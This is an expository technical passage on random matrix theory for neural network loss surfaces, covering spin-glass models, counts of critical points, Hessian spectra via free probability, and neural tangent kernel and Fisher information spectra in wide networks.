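- The network has only $N$ different weight values, where $N^d$ is the number of paths, and every ordered product of $d$ of them occurs equally often. In the example $N$ is 100.
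- The squares of these weights add up to $N$, so the weights lie on a sphere.
- The loss is the absolute error or the hinge loss, both of which consist of two straight pieces. A random variable independent of the network's output decides which piece applies, and this makes the average loss linear in the output.

They support the third assumption with earlier findings that up to 95% of a network's weights can be redundant. They also trained a network on handwritten digits whose weights could take only three values, and it lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. Up to constants that do not affect the critical points, the loss is then

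$$F(w) = \frac{1}{N^{(d-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_d=1}^{N} X_{i_1\dots i_d}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_d}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N w_i^2 = N.$$

This is the energy of the spherical spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet in which the $w_i$ are the spins and the random numbers $X$ set the strength of their interactions.

### The Hessian at a critical point

All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so we can compute the Hessian at just one, $w = (\sqrt N, 0, \dots, 0)$. There, $F$ depends only on the coefficient $X_{1\dots1}$. Its gradient along the sphere depends only on coefficients with exactly one index different from 1. The second derivatives $\partial^2F/\partial w_a\partial w_b$ along the sphere depend only on coefficients with exactly two such indices. These three sets of random coefficients don't overlap, so the value, the gradient and the second derivatives are independent. Requiring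 the gradient to be zero therefore does not change the distribution of the second derivatives.

The second derivatives along the sphere are not yet the Hessian, because the sphere is curved. Moving from $w$ in a direction $e$ along a great circle also bends the path toward the center, which subtracts $w^\top\nabla F/N$ from the curvature $e^\top\nabla^2F\,e$. For a polynomial whose terms all have degree $d$, $w^\top\nabla F = d\,F$. Writing $u = F/N$ for the loss per dimension gives

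$$H = W - d\,u\,I.$$

The matrix $W$ is symmetric, and its entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussians, with variance $d(d-1)/N$ off the diagonal and twice that on it. Such a matrix belongs to the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, or GOE, whose distribution does not change under rotation. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved that the Hessian has this form. Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, derives it step by step, using energies smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

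The spectrum of $W$ follows from the leave-one-out argument used for regression, except that a row and a column now take the place of a sample. Suppose the off-diagonal entries have variance $s^2/N$. The formula for the inverse of a block matrix gives each diagonal entry of the resolvent as

$$Q_{ii} = \frac{1}{W_{ii} - z - w_i^\top Q_{-i}\,w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$th column without its diagonal entry and $Q_{-i}$ is the resolvent of the matrix without row and column $i$. The two are independent, so by the trace lemma the quadratic form is close to $s^2m(z)$, and $W_{ii}$ is negligible. Averaging over $i$ gives

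$$m = \frac{1}{-z - s^2m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s^2m^2 + zm + 1 = 0.$$

Solving for $m$ and applying the inversion formula produces the semicircle law,

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{4s^2 - x^2}}{2\pi s^2} \quad\text{for } |x|\le 2s.$$

The argument depends only on the variance of the entries, so the law also holds for Wigner matrices, which are symmetric matrices with independent entries that need not be Gaussian.

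In the spin glass $s^2 = d(d-1)$. The eigenvalues of $H$ therefore fill a semicircle centered at $-du$ that extends $2\sqrt{d(d-1)}$ to either side. Lowering the loss shifts the semicircle to the right without changing its shape. The left edge reaches zero when

$$u = -E_\infty, \qquad E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{d}},$$

which is $-1.633$ for $d = 3$. Below this loss the whole semicircle is positive, so a typical critical point is a minimum. Above it, the index depends only on the ratio of $u$ to $-E_\infty$. It is 0.7% where the loss is $-0.95\,E_\infty$, 20% at $-0.5\,E_\infty$ and one half at zero.

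### Layers of minima and saddles

The semicircle describes typical critical points, but there are so many critical points that untypical ones count too. The Kac-Rice formula gives their average number:

$$\mathbb E[\text{number of critical points}] = \int p_w(0)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|\det H|\;\big|\;\nabla F(w)=0\,\big]\,dw,$$

where $p_w(0)$ is the probability density of the gradient at the value zero. The determinant corrects for the fact that a gradient that changes rapidly is close to zero only within a small volume around the critical point. To count only critical points with a given loss or a given number of negative eigenvalues, one restricts the expectation to them.

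Auffinger and his co-authors evaluated this formula for the spin glass. On average, about $e^{N\Theta_k(u)}$ critical points with exactly $k$ negative eigenvalues have a loss per dimension below $u$. For $u \le -E_\infty$ the exponent is

$$\Theta_k(u) = \tfrac12\log(d-1) - \frac{d-2}{4(d-1)}\,u^2 - (k+1)\,I(u), \qquad I(u) = \frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\!\!\sqrt{x^2-E_\infty^2}\;dx.$$

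The last term comes from an identity that relates the count to the position of the $(k+1)$th smallest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix. Below the threshold, this eigenvalue and the $k$ smaller ones must all lie outside the semicircle. The probability is about $e^{-NI(u)}$ for one eigenvalue to lie that far out and about $e^{-(k+1)NI(u)}$ for $k+1$ of them. Each additional negative eigenvalue therefore makes critical points exponentially rarer.

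Where $\Theta_k$ is negative, critical points with $k$ negative eigenvalues are unlikely to exist. Let $-E_k$ be the loss at which $\Theta_k$ crosses zero. For $d=3$ the formula gives $-E_0 = -1.657$, $-E_1 = -1.653$ and $-E_2 = -1.650$, and the sequence converges to $-1.633$. With high probability, no critical points lie below $-1.657$. All critical points between $-1.657$ and $-1.653$ are minima. Between $-1.653$ and $-1.650$ there are also saddles with one negative eigenvalue. Saddles with two appear above $-1.650$, and so on.

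Above $-1.633$ there are no minima, and no saddles with any fixed number of negative eigenvalues. A minimum there would require a positive fraction of the eigenvalues to move away from their usual positions in the semicircle. This has probability of order $e^{-CN^2}$, so even with $e^{N\Theta}$ critical points, the expected number of minima there tends to zero as $N$ grows.

All the minima therefore lie in a narrow band. With three weight layers, the highest is only about 1.5% above the global minimum, as a fraction of the global minimum's absolute value. The band widens as layers are added, and with ten it runs from $-2.135$ to $-1.897$, or 11%. Minima are also a tiny fraction of the critical points. For $d = 3$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the exponents give about $10^{150}$ critical points, of which about a million are minima.

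These are averages, and rare landscapes with enormous numbers of critical points could in principle dominate them. Auffinger (2020), in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, ruled this out for saddles with a fixed number of negative eigenvalues by showing that the typical number of such saddles has the same exponent as the average number wherever both exponents are positive.

Choromanska and her co-authors conclude that gradient descent should get past the high saddles, which have many directions of descent, and end up in the band, where any minimum is nearly as good as any other. They also conclude that reaching the global minimum from there should take exponentially long, because the path from one minimum to another has to cross a saddle, and the height of the climb grows in proportion to $N$. In their simulations of spin glasses with 25 to 500 dimensions, the final losses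 concentrated around $-E_\infty$ as the dimension grew, which is the top of the band, where the minima are most numerous.

### How much of this carries over to networks

For comparison, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. The final test losses varied less from run to run in wider networks, even after rescaling. In networks with up to 100 hidden units, they computed the Hessian at the end of training, and the index was of the order of 0.01 or less. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. They took this as a sign that finding the exact global minimum would be of little use.

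The agreement is qualitative. These networks had one hidden layer and so two layers of weights, which corresponds to $d=2$, where the spin glass is trivial. $F$ is then a quadratic form on the sphere, its $2N$ critical points are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and $E_0$ and $E_\infty$ coincide. At this depth, the spin glass therefore has neither the band nor the layers of critical points that the networks were meant to illustrate.

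The assumptions are the more obvious weakness. In *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015), three of the original authors called them "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some of them could be dropped. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption they found hardest to accept, that paths switch on and off independently of the data. If it held, every unit would be active on about the same share of examples. These shares were fairly similar in networks with random weights and random inputs, but in trained networks they varied widely from unit to unit. The share of units active on a given example varied much less from example to example.

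Baskerville and his co-authors also removed the restriction to ReLUs by approximating an arbitrary activation function with straight pieces. Unlike the pieces of a ReLU, these need not pass through the origin, and their offsets add a fixed polynomial of lower degree to $F$. In the Hessian, they contribute a matrix of rank two, which is too low a rank to change the exponent of the average number of critical points below a given loss. The activation function appears only in a factor in front of the exponential. The layered structure still holds in a slightly weaker form, in which critical points between $-E_k$ and $-E_{k+1}$ have at most $k+2$ negative eigenvalues.

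They point out that this result shows both that the layers are not specific to ReLUs and that the model misses the effect of the activation function, which can make a large difference in training. They list two further problems. First, measured Hessians have several large outliers and a great many eigenvalues near zero, while a shifted semicircle has neither. Second, even a correct count of critical points may be of little use for understanding gradient descent, which runs for far less than exponential time and visits only a tiny part of the landscape.

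Adding a signal to the random function restores some of the missing structure. The shifted semicircle can then acquire a single isolated eigenvalue at its lower end. According to the lecture notes *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), this eigenvalue can turn a minimum into a saddle with a descent direction that points partly toward the signal, and this is the mechanism that matters in phase retrieval.

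### A Wishart matrix plus a Wigner matrix

The spin-glass model has no training set. Its loss is defined on a single random example, so the dimension ratio $c$, on which the linear regression results depended, does not appear. Pennington and Bahri (2017) reintroduce $c$ in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*. They use squared error and start from the exact decomposition $H = G + R$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $R$ is the residual part.

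In their simplest model, $G$ is a Wishart matrix, the sample covariance matrix of independent data, so its spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio $c$. For networks with several outputs, each output of each example counts as one sample. The size of the residual part $R$ depends on the errors. If the loss per output $\varepsilon$ is half the mean squared error, a typical error has size $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the model takes $R$ to be a Wigner matrix with $s^2 = 2\varepsilon$.

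The spectra of $G$ and $R$ alone do not determine the spectrum of their sum. For example, suppose two matrices each have half their eigenvalues at $+1$ and half at $-1$. If they are equal, the eigenvalues of the sum are $+2$ and $-2$. If one is the negative of the other, the sum is zero. If the matrices are large and the eigenvectors of one are unrelated to those of the other, the eigenvalues of the sum spread over the interval from $-2$ to $2$, with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{4-x^2})$. Matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated in this way are called freely independent, or free. In practice this means that randomly rotating one of them leaves the spectrum of the sum unchanged.

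For free matrices there is a function of the spectrum that simply adds. Solve the equation for the Stieltjes transform for $z$, so that $z$ becomes a function of $m$, as in the rule for the edges of the Marchenko-Pastur law. The R-transform $\mathcal R$ is what remains after removing the term $-1/m$:

$$z = \mathcal R(-m) - \frac1m.$$

(The minus sign in the argument comes from the convention for the resolvent.) A multiple of the identity, $aI$, has $m = 1/(a-z)$ and hence the constant R-transform $a$. In general, the first coefficient in the expansion of $\mathcal R$ is the mean of the eigenvalues and the second is their variance. Means and variances add for independent random numbers, and for free matrices every coefficient of the R-transform does. So

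$$\mathcal R_{G+R} = \mathcal R_G + \mathcal R_R.$$

Both terms are already at hand. The Marchenko-Pastur equation reads $z = 1/(1+cm) - 1/m$, which gives $\mathcal R_G(-m) = 1/(1+cm)$. The semicircle equation reads $z = -s^2m - 1/m$, which gives $\mathcal R_R(-m) = -2\varepsilon m$. Adding them,

$$z = \frac{1}{1+cm} - 2\varepsilon m - \frac1m,$$

and multiplying by $m(1+cm)$ turns this into a cubic equation for the Stieltjes transform of the Hessian:

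$$2\varepsilon c\,m^3 + (2\varepsilon + zc)\,m^2 + (z + c - 1)\,m + 1 = 0.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the equation becomes the quadratic one for linear regression. For any other value of the loss, applying the inversion formula to its solution gives the spectral density.

### The critical loss

The bottom of the spectrum decides whether a critical point is a minimum. To the left of the spectrum $m$ is positive, and the lower edge is the highest value that $z$ reaches as $m$ varies over the positive numbers. Raising the loss makes the term $-2\varepsilon m$ more negative and pushes the edge down. It reaches zero when both $z$ and its derivative with respect to $m$ vanish, and solving these two conditions gives the critical loss

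$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{1}{16}\Big(1 - 20c - 8c^2 + (1+8c)^{3/2}\Big).$$

At $c = 1/4$ the critical loss is about 0.0435. Critical points below this loss are minima, and those above it are saddles. As $c$ goes to zero, all the eigenvalues of $G$ move to 1 and the critical loss rises to $1/8$, where the semicircle's radius $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals 1.

The residual part has much less effect on the top of the spectrum. At $c=1/4$ and the critical loss, the upper edge is at 2.36, compared with 2.25 for $G$ alone, so the largest stable learning rate drops by only 5%. The sharpness alone therefore gives little indication that the critical point is about to turn into a saddle.

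As $c$ approaches 1, the critical loss falls to zero like $\frac{2}{27}(1-c)^3$, and it stays at zero when there are more parameters than samples. $G$ then has a fraction $1 - 1/c$ of its eigenvalues at zero, and even a very small residual part makes about half of these negative. At $c=2$, for example, a critical point with a very small positive loss has an index of about one quarter. The model therefore has no local minima with positive loss once parameters outnumber samples. Training can still be slow, because the negative eigenvalues created by the residual part are only of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so gradient descent leaves these saddles slowly.

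A newer calculation places the change at the same ratio. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, counts the critical points of

$$\tfrac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{M}\big(V_\mu(w)-V_0\big)^2,$$

where the $V_\mu$ are random Gaussian functions on a sphere in $N$ dimensions and $V_0$ is a common target. This model combines features of both others. It lives on a sphere like the spin glass, but it has samples and squared errors. At any given point, the gradients and second derivatives of a Gaussian function along the sphere are independent. The Hessian therefore really is a Wishart matrix plus a GOE matrix whose variance is proportional to the loss, together with a shift from the curvature of the sphere, and nobody has to assume free independence.

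As in the spin glass, a threshold loss separates a region where most critical points are minima from one where most are saddles. For $V_0 = 0$, Kent-Dobias's formula implies that the threshold reaches zero exactly when $M = N$ ($c = 1$). With fewer functions than dimensions, the points of zero loss can form a smooth surface instead of being isolated. A nonzero target changes the ratio at which the threshold reaches zero.

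### Index and loss: the 3/2 power

Just above the critical loss, the lower edge of the spectrum lies a short distance $\Delta$ below zero, and $\Delta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon - \varepsilon_c$. The density rises from the edge like a square root. The share of negative eigenvalues is then

$$\int_0^{\Delta}\sqrt{x}\,dx \;\propto\; \Delta^{3/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{index} \;\propto\; (\varepsilon - \varepsilon_c)^{3/2}.$$

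At $c=1/4$ and a loss 10% above the critical value, the index is about 0.24%. Quadrupling the excess loss multiplies the index by eight. Saddles just above the critical value therefore have very few directions of descent.

The spin glass follows the same law near $-E_\infty$, because its semicircular eigenvalue density also rises as a square root from its edge and shifts steadily with the loss. The position of the threshold depends on the details of each model, while the exponent does not, so predicting the position is the stricter test.

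### A closer model of the residual part

The Wigner matrix is a crude substitute for $R$ because most second derivatives of the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are exactly zero. Pennington and Bahri refine their model to account for this. The output is linear in the weights of each layer separately, so a second derivative can be nonzero only if it involves one weight from each layer. The two weights must also belong to the same hidden unit, since otherwise no path contains both. If one weight connects input $x_i to an active unit and the other connects that unit to an output, the second derivative of that output is $x_i$.

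$R$ therefore splits into separate blocks, one for each hidden unit. With $n$ units in every layer and $M$ examples, a block has size $2n$ and the form

$$\frac1M\sum_{\text{active examples}}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & e\,x^\top \\ x\,e^\top & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $e$ the vector of errors, and the sum runs over the examples on which the unit is active, about half of them. Each example contributes two nonzero eigenvalues of opposite sign, $\pm|e||x|/M$. For independent Gaussian inputs and errors, $|x|^2$ is close to $n$ and $|e|^2$ to $2\varepsilon n$. The network has $2n^2$ weights and $nM$ targets, so $c = 2n/M$, and the two eigenvalues are close to $\pm c\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$.

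The contributions of different examples have unrelated eigenvectors, so their R-transforms add up to

$$\mathcal R_R(-m) = -\frac{\varepsilon c\,m}{2 - \varepsilon c^2m^2}.$$

To lowest order in $m$ this is a semicircle with variance $\varepsilon c/2$ instead of $2\varepsilon$. At $c=1/4$ the variance is 16 times smaller than in the Wigner model, because most entries of $R$ are zero. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. If $G$ keeps its Marchenko-Pastur spectrum with mean 1, the critical loss at $c=1/4$ rises from 0.0435 to about 0.63. The exponent is still 3/2, since the density still begins like a square root. The decay near $c=1$ is still cubic, with a coefficient four times as large.

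### Tests on small networks

Pennington and Bahri tested free independence on the two parts of the Hessian of a small trained network, $G$ and $R$. They compared the spectrum of $G + R$ with that of $G + ORO^\top$, where $O$ is a random rotation. If the two parts are free, the rotation should make no difference, and they found only small discrepancies. The test concerns how the eigenvectors of $G$ and $R$ are related, and it doesn't check whether each part has the spectrum that the model assigns to it. Later measurements are less favorable to those assigned spectra, since the spectra of small trained networks fit neither the Wishart nor the Wigner law.

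To test the relation between index and loss, they needed many critical points, including saddles, where ordinary training rarely stops. They collected these points in about 50,000 runs on tanh networks of width 16, trained to memorize random targets. (Tanh is a smooth alternative to the ReLU that levels off at $-1$ and $1$.) At small index, curves with exponent 3/2 fitted the results well for every dimension ratio they tried. This supports the square-root edge but doesn't show which of the models with that edge is correct.

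The fits also yielded a critical loss for each ratio, and here theory and experiment part ways. The fitted values lie close to

$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2.$$

Pennington and Bahri left the derivation of this formula as an open problem. For comparison, linear regression on random targets of variance one has a minimum loss of $\frac12(1-c)$, because its $p$ weights can fit a share $c$ of the squared targets. The loss at the networks' minima is lower by another factor of $1-c$.

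| Dimension ratio $c$ | Critical loss, Wigner model of $R$ | Critical loss, refined model of $R$ | Fit to tanh networks, $\frac12(1-c)^2$ | Linear regression, $\frac12(1-c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0435 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The absolute numbers in the two model columns are not very informative, because they assume that the eigenvalues of $G$ average 1. If the average is $a$, both thresholds change by a factor of $a^2$. But no fixed factor can make the predicted thresholds match the fitted one's dependence on $c$, because the fitted threshold vanishes quadratically as $c$ approaches 1 and both predicted ones vanish cubically. Close to $c=1$, the tanh networks therefore have minima at losses where the models, with a fixed scale for $G$, allow only saddles.

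## Wide networks at random initialization

Pennington and Bahri had to assume a distribution for each part of the Hessian. No such assumption is needed at initialization, because the weights are drawn from a known distribution. The Hessian is then a random matrix whose distribution follows from that of the weights, the architecture and the data. It is hard to analyze because the activation function acts on each entry of a random matrix separately, and the resulting entries are neither independent nor Gaussian.

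### The output layer as regression on random features

Take a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $N$ units and a single output,

$$f(x) = a^\top h, \qquad h = \phi(Wx),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and the entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The output is linear in $a$. For half the squared error, the block of the Hessian that belongs to the output weights is therefore

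$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i h_i^\top,$$

the Gram matrix of the hidden features. This is the Hessian of linear regression with $h_i$ in place of $x_i$. The Marchenko-Pastur law need not apply, though, because all $N$ features come from the same $d$ inputs.

Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, calculated the bulk of this matrix for Gaussian inputs when $d$, $N$ and $n$ grow together. They required that $\phi(\xi)$ average to zero for a standard Gaussian $\xi$. The activation then enters only through two constants,

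$$\eta = \mathbb E\big[\phi(\xi)^2\big], \qquad \zeta = \big(\mathbb E\,\phi'(\xi)\big)^2.$$

The first is the variance of a feature, and the second is the part of that variance explained by the best linear fit to $\phi$.

To see why nothing else matters, consider two hidden units with weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$. Their inputs have correlation $\rho = w_i^\top w_j$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The covariance of the two features is $\zeta\rho$ plus terms in $\rho^2$ and higher powers, which are too small to affect the bulk. For given weights, the features therefore have a covariance close to

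$$C = (\eta-\zeta)\,I + \zeta\,WW^\top.$$

The nonlinear part of the activation acts like independent noise added to a linear network. Since $WW^\top$ itself follows a Marchenko-Pastur law, we can insert $C$ into the deterministic equivalent for correlated inputs. With $c = N/n$, $\psi = d/N$ and $u = m\,(1 - c - czm)$, the result is

$$1 + zm = (\eta-\zeta)\,u + \frac{\zeta u}{1+\zeta u/\psi}.$$

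Clearing the denominators gives a polynomial equation of degree at most four for the Stieltjes transform $m$. Pennington and Worah derived the same equation with a longer argument, in which they expanded the traces of powers of the matrix and counted the graphs that correspond to the terms.

For the ReLU, both constants take one line each. Its mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and its mean square is $1/2$, so its variance is $\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi} = 0.341$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives $\eta = 1$. The slope of the ReLU is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is $1/2$, and

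$$\zeta = \frac{1/4}{0.341} = 0.733.$$

With as many inputs as hidden units and four samples per hidden unit, the edge rule puts the bulk of the spectrum for this shifted ReLU between 0.11 and 3.99, which gives a condition number of about 36. For a linear activation ($\zeta = 1$), the bulk runs from 0 to 4.85.

If $\zeta = 0$, the equation becomes the Marchenko-Pastur equation with ratio $c$, and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, as for independent inputs. Every even function with mean zero, such as the absolute value minus its mean, has $\zeta = 0$ because its positive and negative slopes cancel. When $N = d$, a layer with $\zeta = 0$ leaves the spectrum of the data unchanged. Pennington and Worah conjectured that the spectrum stays unchanged through any number of such layers. In simulations with $\zeta = 0$, the spectrum after ten layers approached the one-layer prediction as the width grew,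 while for other values of $\zeta$ a gap remained.

The nonlinearity also removes zero eigenvalues. If a network has as many hidden units as samples, and the number of inputs $d$ is half the number of samples, the output weights can fit random targets exactly for any nonlinear activation. With a linear activation, half of the squared error remains because the features span only $d$ directions.

An ordinary ReLU, without its mean subtracted, gives the same bulk apart from scale but adds an outlier at about $N/2\pi$, or 159 for a thousand hidden units. Le Cun and colleagues had described this effect of a nonzero input mean. *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi, 2021) also describes the eigenvectors that follow this outlier when the hidden layer is much wider than the input. The next $d$ eigenvectors correspond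 to linear functions of the input, and those in the cluster below them correspond to products of pairs of inputs.

### Both layers together

The first-layer weights also contribute curvature. Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, calculated the spectrum of this matrix for the weights of both layers, with unlimited Gaussian data and $N$ each of inputs, hidden units and outputs. The Fisher information matrix measures how much a model's predicted distribution changes when its parameters change. For squared loss, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

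The linear network's output is $W_2W_1x$, and small changes to the weights change $W_2W_1$ by $dW_2\,W_1 + W_2\,dW_1$. So $N^2$ of the $2N^2$ eigenvalues are sums of one eigenvalue of $W_1W_1^\top$ and one of $W_2W_2^\top$. The eigenvalues of each matrix range from 0 to 4, so the largest sum is 8. The other $N^2$ eigenvalues are zero, because replacing $W_1$ by $AW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every invertible matrix $A$.

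A nonlinear activation breaks this symmetry. The spectrum then depends on $\eta$, $\zeta$ and a third constant, $\eta' = \mathbb E[\phi'(\xi)^2]$. Its edges are

$$\lambda_{\min} = \eta - \zeta, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \tfrac12\Big(\eta + \eta' + 6\zeta + \sqrt{(\eta'-\eta)^2 + 64\zeta^2}\Big).$$

| Activation, scaled to $\eta = 1$ | $\zeta$ | $\eta'$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Largest stable learning rate | Steps to shrink every error a thousandfold |
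|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.25 | no limit as $N$ grows |
| Error function | 0.914 | 1.226 | 0.086 | 7.51 | 0.27 | about 300 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.733 | 1.467 | 0.267 | 6.38 | 0.31 | 83 |
| $\big(x + \sqrt6\,(x^2-1)\big)/\sqrt{13}$ | 0.077 | 1.923 | 0.923 | 2.25 | 0.89 | 8 |

The last two columns apply near a zero-error minimum whose weights still look random, where the residual part vanishes. The quadratic activation in the last row minimizes the ratio of the mean squared eigenvalue to the square of the mean eigenvalue, but Pennington and Worah warn that it grows too fast to be safe in practice. They tested this ratio on more ordinary activations. They started a network at the correct weights, perturbed its targets slightly and measured how much the best single gradient step lowered the loss. The reduction in loss closely followed the predicted ratio as the activation's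 shape varied.

Convergence to the limit is slow at the lower end of the spectrum, where networks of width 128 still deviate visibly. In random networks, the entries of the Fisher matrix that link weights of different units are only of order $1/\sqrt N$, according to *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* (2018).

### The neural tangent kernel

For deeper networks, it helps to replace the $p\times p$ Gauss-Newton matrix with a smaller matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a factor. Let $J$ be the $n\times p$ matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ of the output. For squared loss,

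$$G = \frac1n J^\top J, \qquad K = JJ^\top.$$

The $n\times n$ matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry $K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)^\top\nabla f(x_j)$ measures how much a gradient step on example $j$ changes the output on example $i$. If $Kv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \ne 0$, multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $J^\top J\,(J^\top v) = \lambda\,(J^\top v)$, so $\lambda/n$ is an eigenvalue of $G$ with eigenvector $J^\top v$. The same argument in the other direction shows that $G$ and $K/n$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With a million weights and a thousand examples, $K$ has only $10^6$ entries, compared with $10^{12}$ for $G$.

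The kernel also determines how quickly gradient descent reduces the training errors. With squared loss and very small steps, the vector $e$ of training errors obeys $\dot e = -\frac1n Ke$, so each eigenvalue of $G$ is the rate at which one pattern of errors decays. For other losses, $G$ weights each example by the second derivative $\ell''$. In binary classification with cross-entropy, this weight is $1/(2 + e^{f} + e^{-f})$, which is $1/4$ at the decision boundary and approaches zero as predictions become more confident, so the spectrum of $G$ changes during training even if $K$ does not.

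### Width and the largest stable learning rate

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, used this kernel to find how the eigenvalues scale with width. They considered random networks of any fixed depth with a fixed number of outputs. For independent random inputs, all diagonal entries of $K$ are nearly equal, and so are all the others. Call them $N\alpha$ and $N\beta$. The vector of ones is then an eigenvector, and the corresponding eigenvalue of $G$ is

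$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{N}{n}\big(\alpha + (n-1)\beta\big) \approx N\beta \quad\text{for large } n.$$

The trace of $G$ is $N\alpha$ and the network has on the order of $N^2$ parameters, so the mean eigenvalue is of order $1/N$. The largest eigenvalue is of order $N$. The loss is therefore almost flat in most directions and extremely sharply curved in a few.

As an example, take one hidden ReLU layer with $N$ inputs, $N$ hidden units, one output and no biases, and draw the weights with variance $2/N$, a common choice for ReLUs. Each layer contributes 1 to $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 2$. Two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, which removes the first layer's contribution to $\beta$. The output layer's contribution is the squared mean of a hidden feature, $1/\pi$. The mean eigenvalue is $2/N$, the largest is $N/\pi$, and gradient descent is stable only for

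$$\eta_{\text{lr}} < \frac{2\pi}{N},$$

where $\eta_{\text{lr}}$ is the learning rate. For a width of 1,000 the limit is 0.0063, and every doubling of the width halves it.

The outlier disappears if $\beta = 0$, which happens for odd activations such as tanh in networks without biases. The networks in the table above, whose activations have mean zero, also have $\beta = 0$, and their largest eigenvalue stays bounded.

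The limit strictly applies only near a minimum with zero loss and random-looking weights. Karakida and colleagues still found that it separated converging from diverging runs well in networks with three hidden layers. They trained some of these networks on random data and others for one pass through 50,000 handwritten digits, starting from weights that need not resemble those at a minimum.

The dependence on width comes from the choice of parameters. In the NTK parameterization, named after the neural tangent kernel, the initial weights have variance 1 and the network multiplies them by $\sqrt{2/N}$. The network computes the same function as before, but every derivative with respect to a weight is multiplied by $\sqrt{2/N}$. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ becomes $2/\pi$ and the limit on the learning rate becomes $\pi$, whatever the width.

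### The whole Hessian during infinitely wide training

In the NTK parameterization, each weight of a very wide network barely moves during training. As the width goes to infinity with the training set fixed, $K$ approaches a non-random matrix and stays there. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, worked out what this means for the whole Hessian $H = G + R$:

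- The product $GR$ tends to zero, so the two parts act on perpendicular sets of directions. The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are simply those of $G$ together with those of $R$.
- For squared loss, the spectrum of $G$ does not change during training.
- The squares of the eigenvalues of $R$ have a finite sum at the start, and this sum falls to zero as the errors vanish. The sums of their third and higher powers are zero in the limit throughout.

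The last point means that $R$ has more and more eigenvalues of smaller and smaller size. For example, if $R$ has $k$ eigenvalues, each equal to $\pm1/\sqrt k$, their squares add up to 1 but their fourth powers add up to only $1/k$. An infinitely wide network therefore starts with many directions of negative curvature, but the curvature in each is negligible. Jacot and his co-authors compared the predicted sums of the first four powers of the eigenvalues of $H$ with averages over 250 networks of width 5,000, trained on 256 small images of digits, and found close agreement.

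In this limit, where the training set stays fixed, perpendicular $G$ and $R$ are consistent with the free independence that Pennington and Bahri assumed. Both matrices act on a vanishing share of all directions, and two small random subspaces of a huge space are nearly perpendicular. In the proportional limit, each matrix acts on a sizable share of the directions, so adding $R$ can push eigenvalues of $G$ below zero.

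Depth changes the kernel as well. In some networks signals from different inputs become more and more alike from layer to layer, and in others they become unrelated. If the kernel's off-diagonal entries are a fraction $r$ of the diagonal ones, its condition number is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{1-r}.$$

With a thousand examples, this is about 9,000 for $r = 0.9$ and 112 for $r = 0.1$. Jacot and colleagues suggest that normalization speeds up training partly because it makes the network treat different inputs less alike.

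### From one layer to the next

Taking the width to infinity with a fixed training set leaves out the sampling effects that dominated in linear regression. In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang (2020) let the number of examples grow in proportion to the width and followed the spectrum from layer to layer. They assumed activations with mean zero and $\eta = 1$, and nearly perpendicular inputs of length about one.

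Let $\mu_\ell$ be the limiting spectral density of the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products between the examples' features in layer $\ell$. Then

$$\mu_\ell = \mathrm{MP}_{n/N_\ell} \boxtimes \big((1-\zeta) + \zeta\,\mu_{\ell-1}\big).$$

The expression in parentheses replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the previous layer with $1 - \zeta + \zeta\lambda$, which pulls it toward 1. The operation $\boxtimes$ then gives the spectrum of the sample covariance of $N_\ell$ random samples whose true covariance has these new eigenvalues. The hidden units act as the samples.

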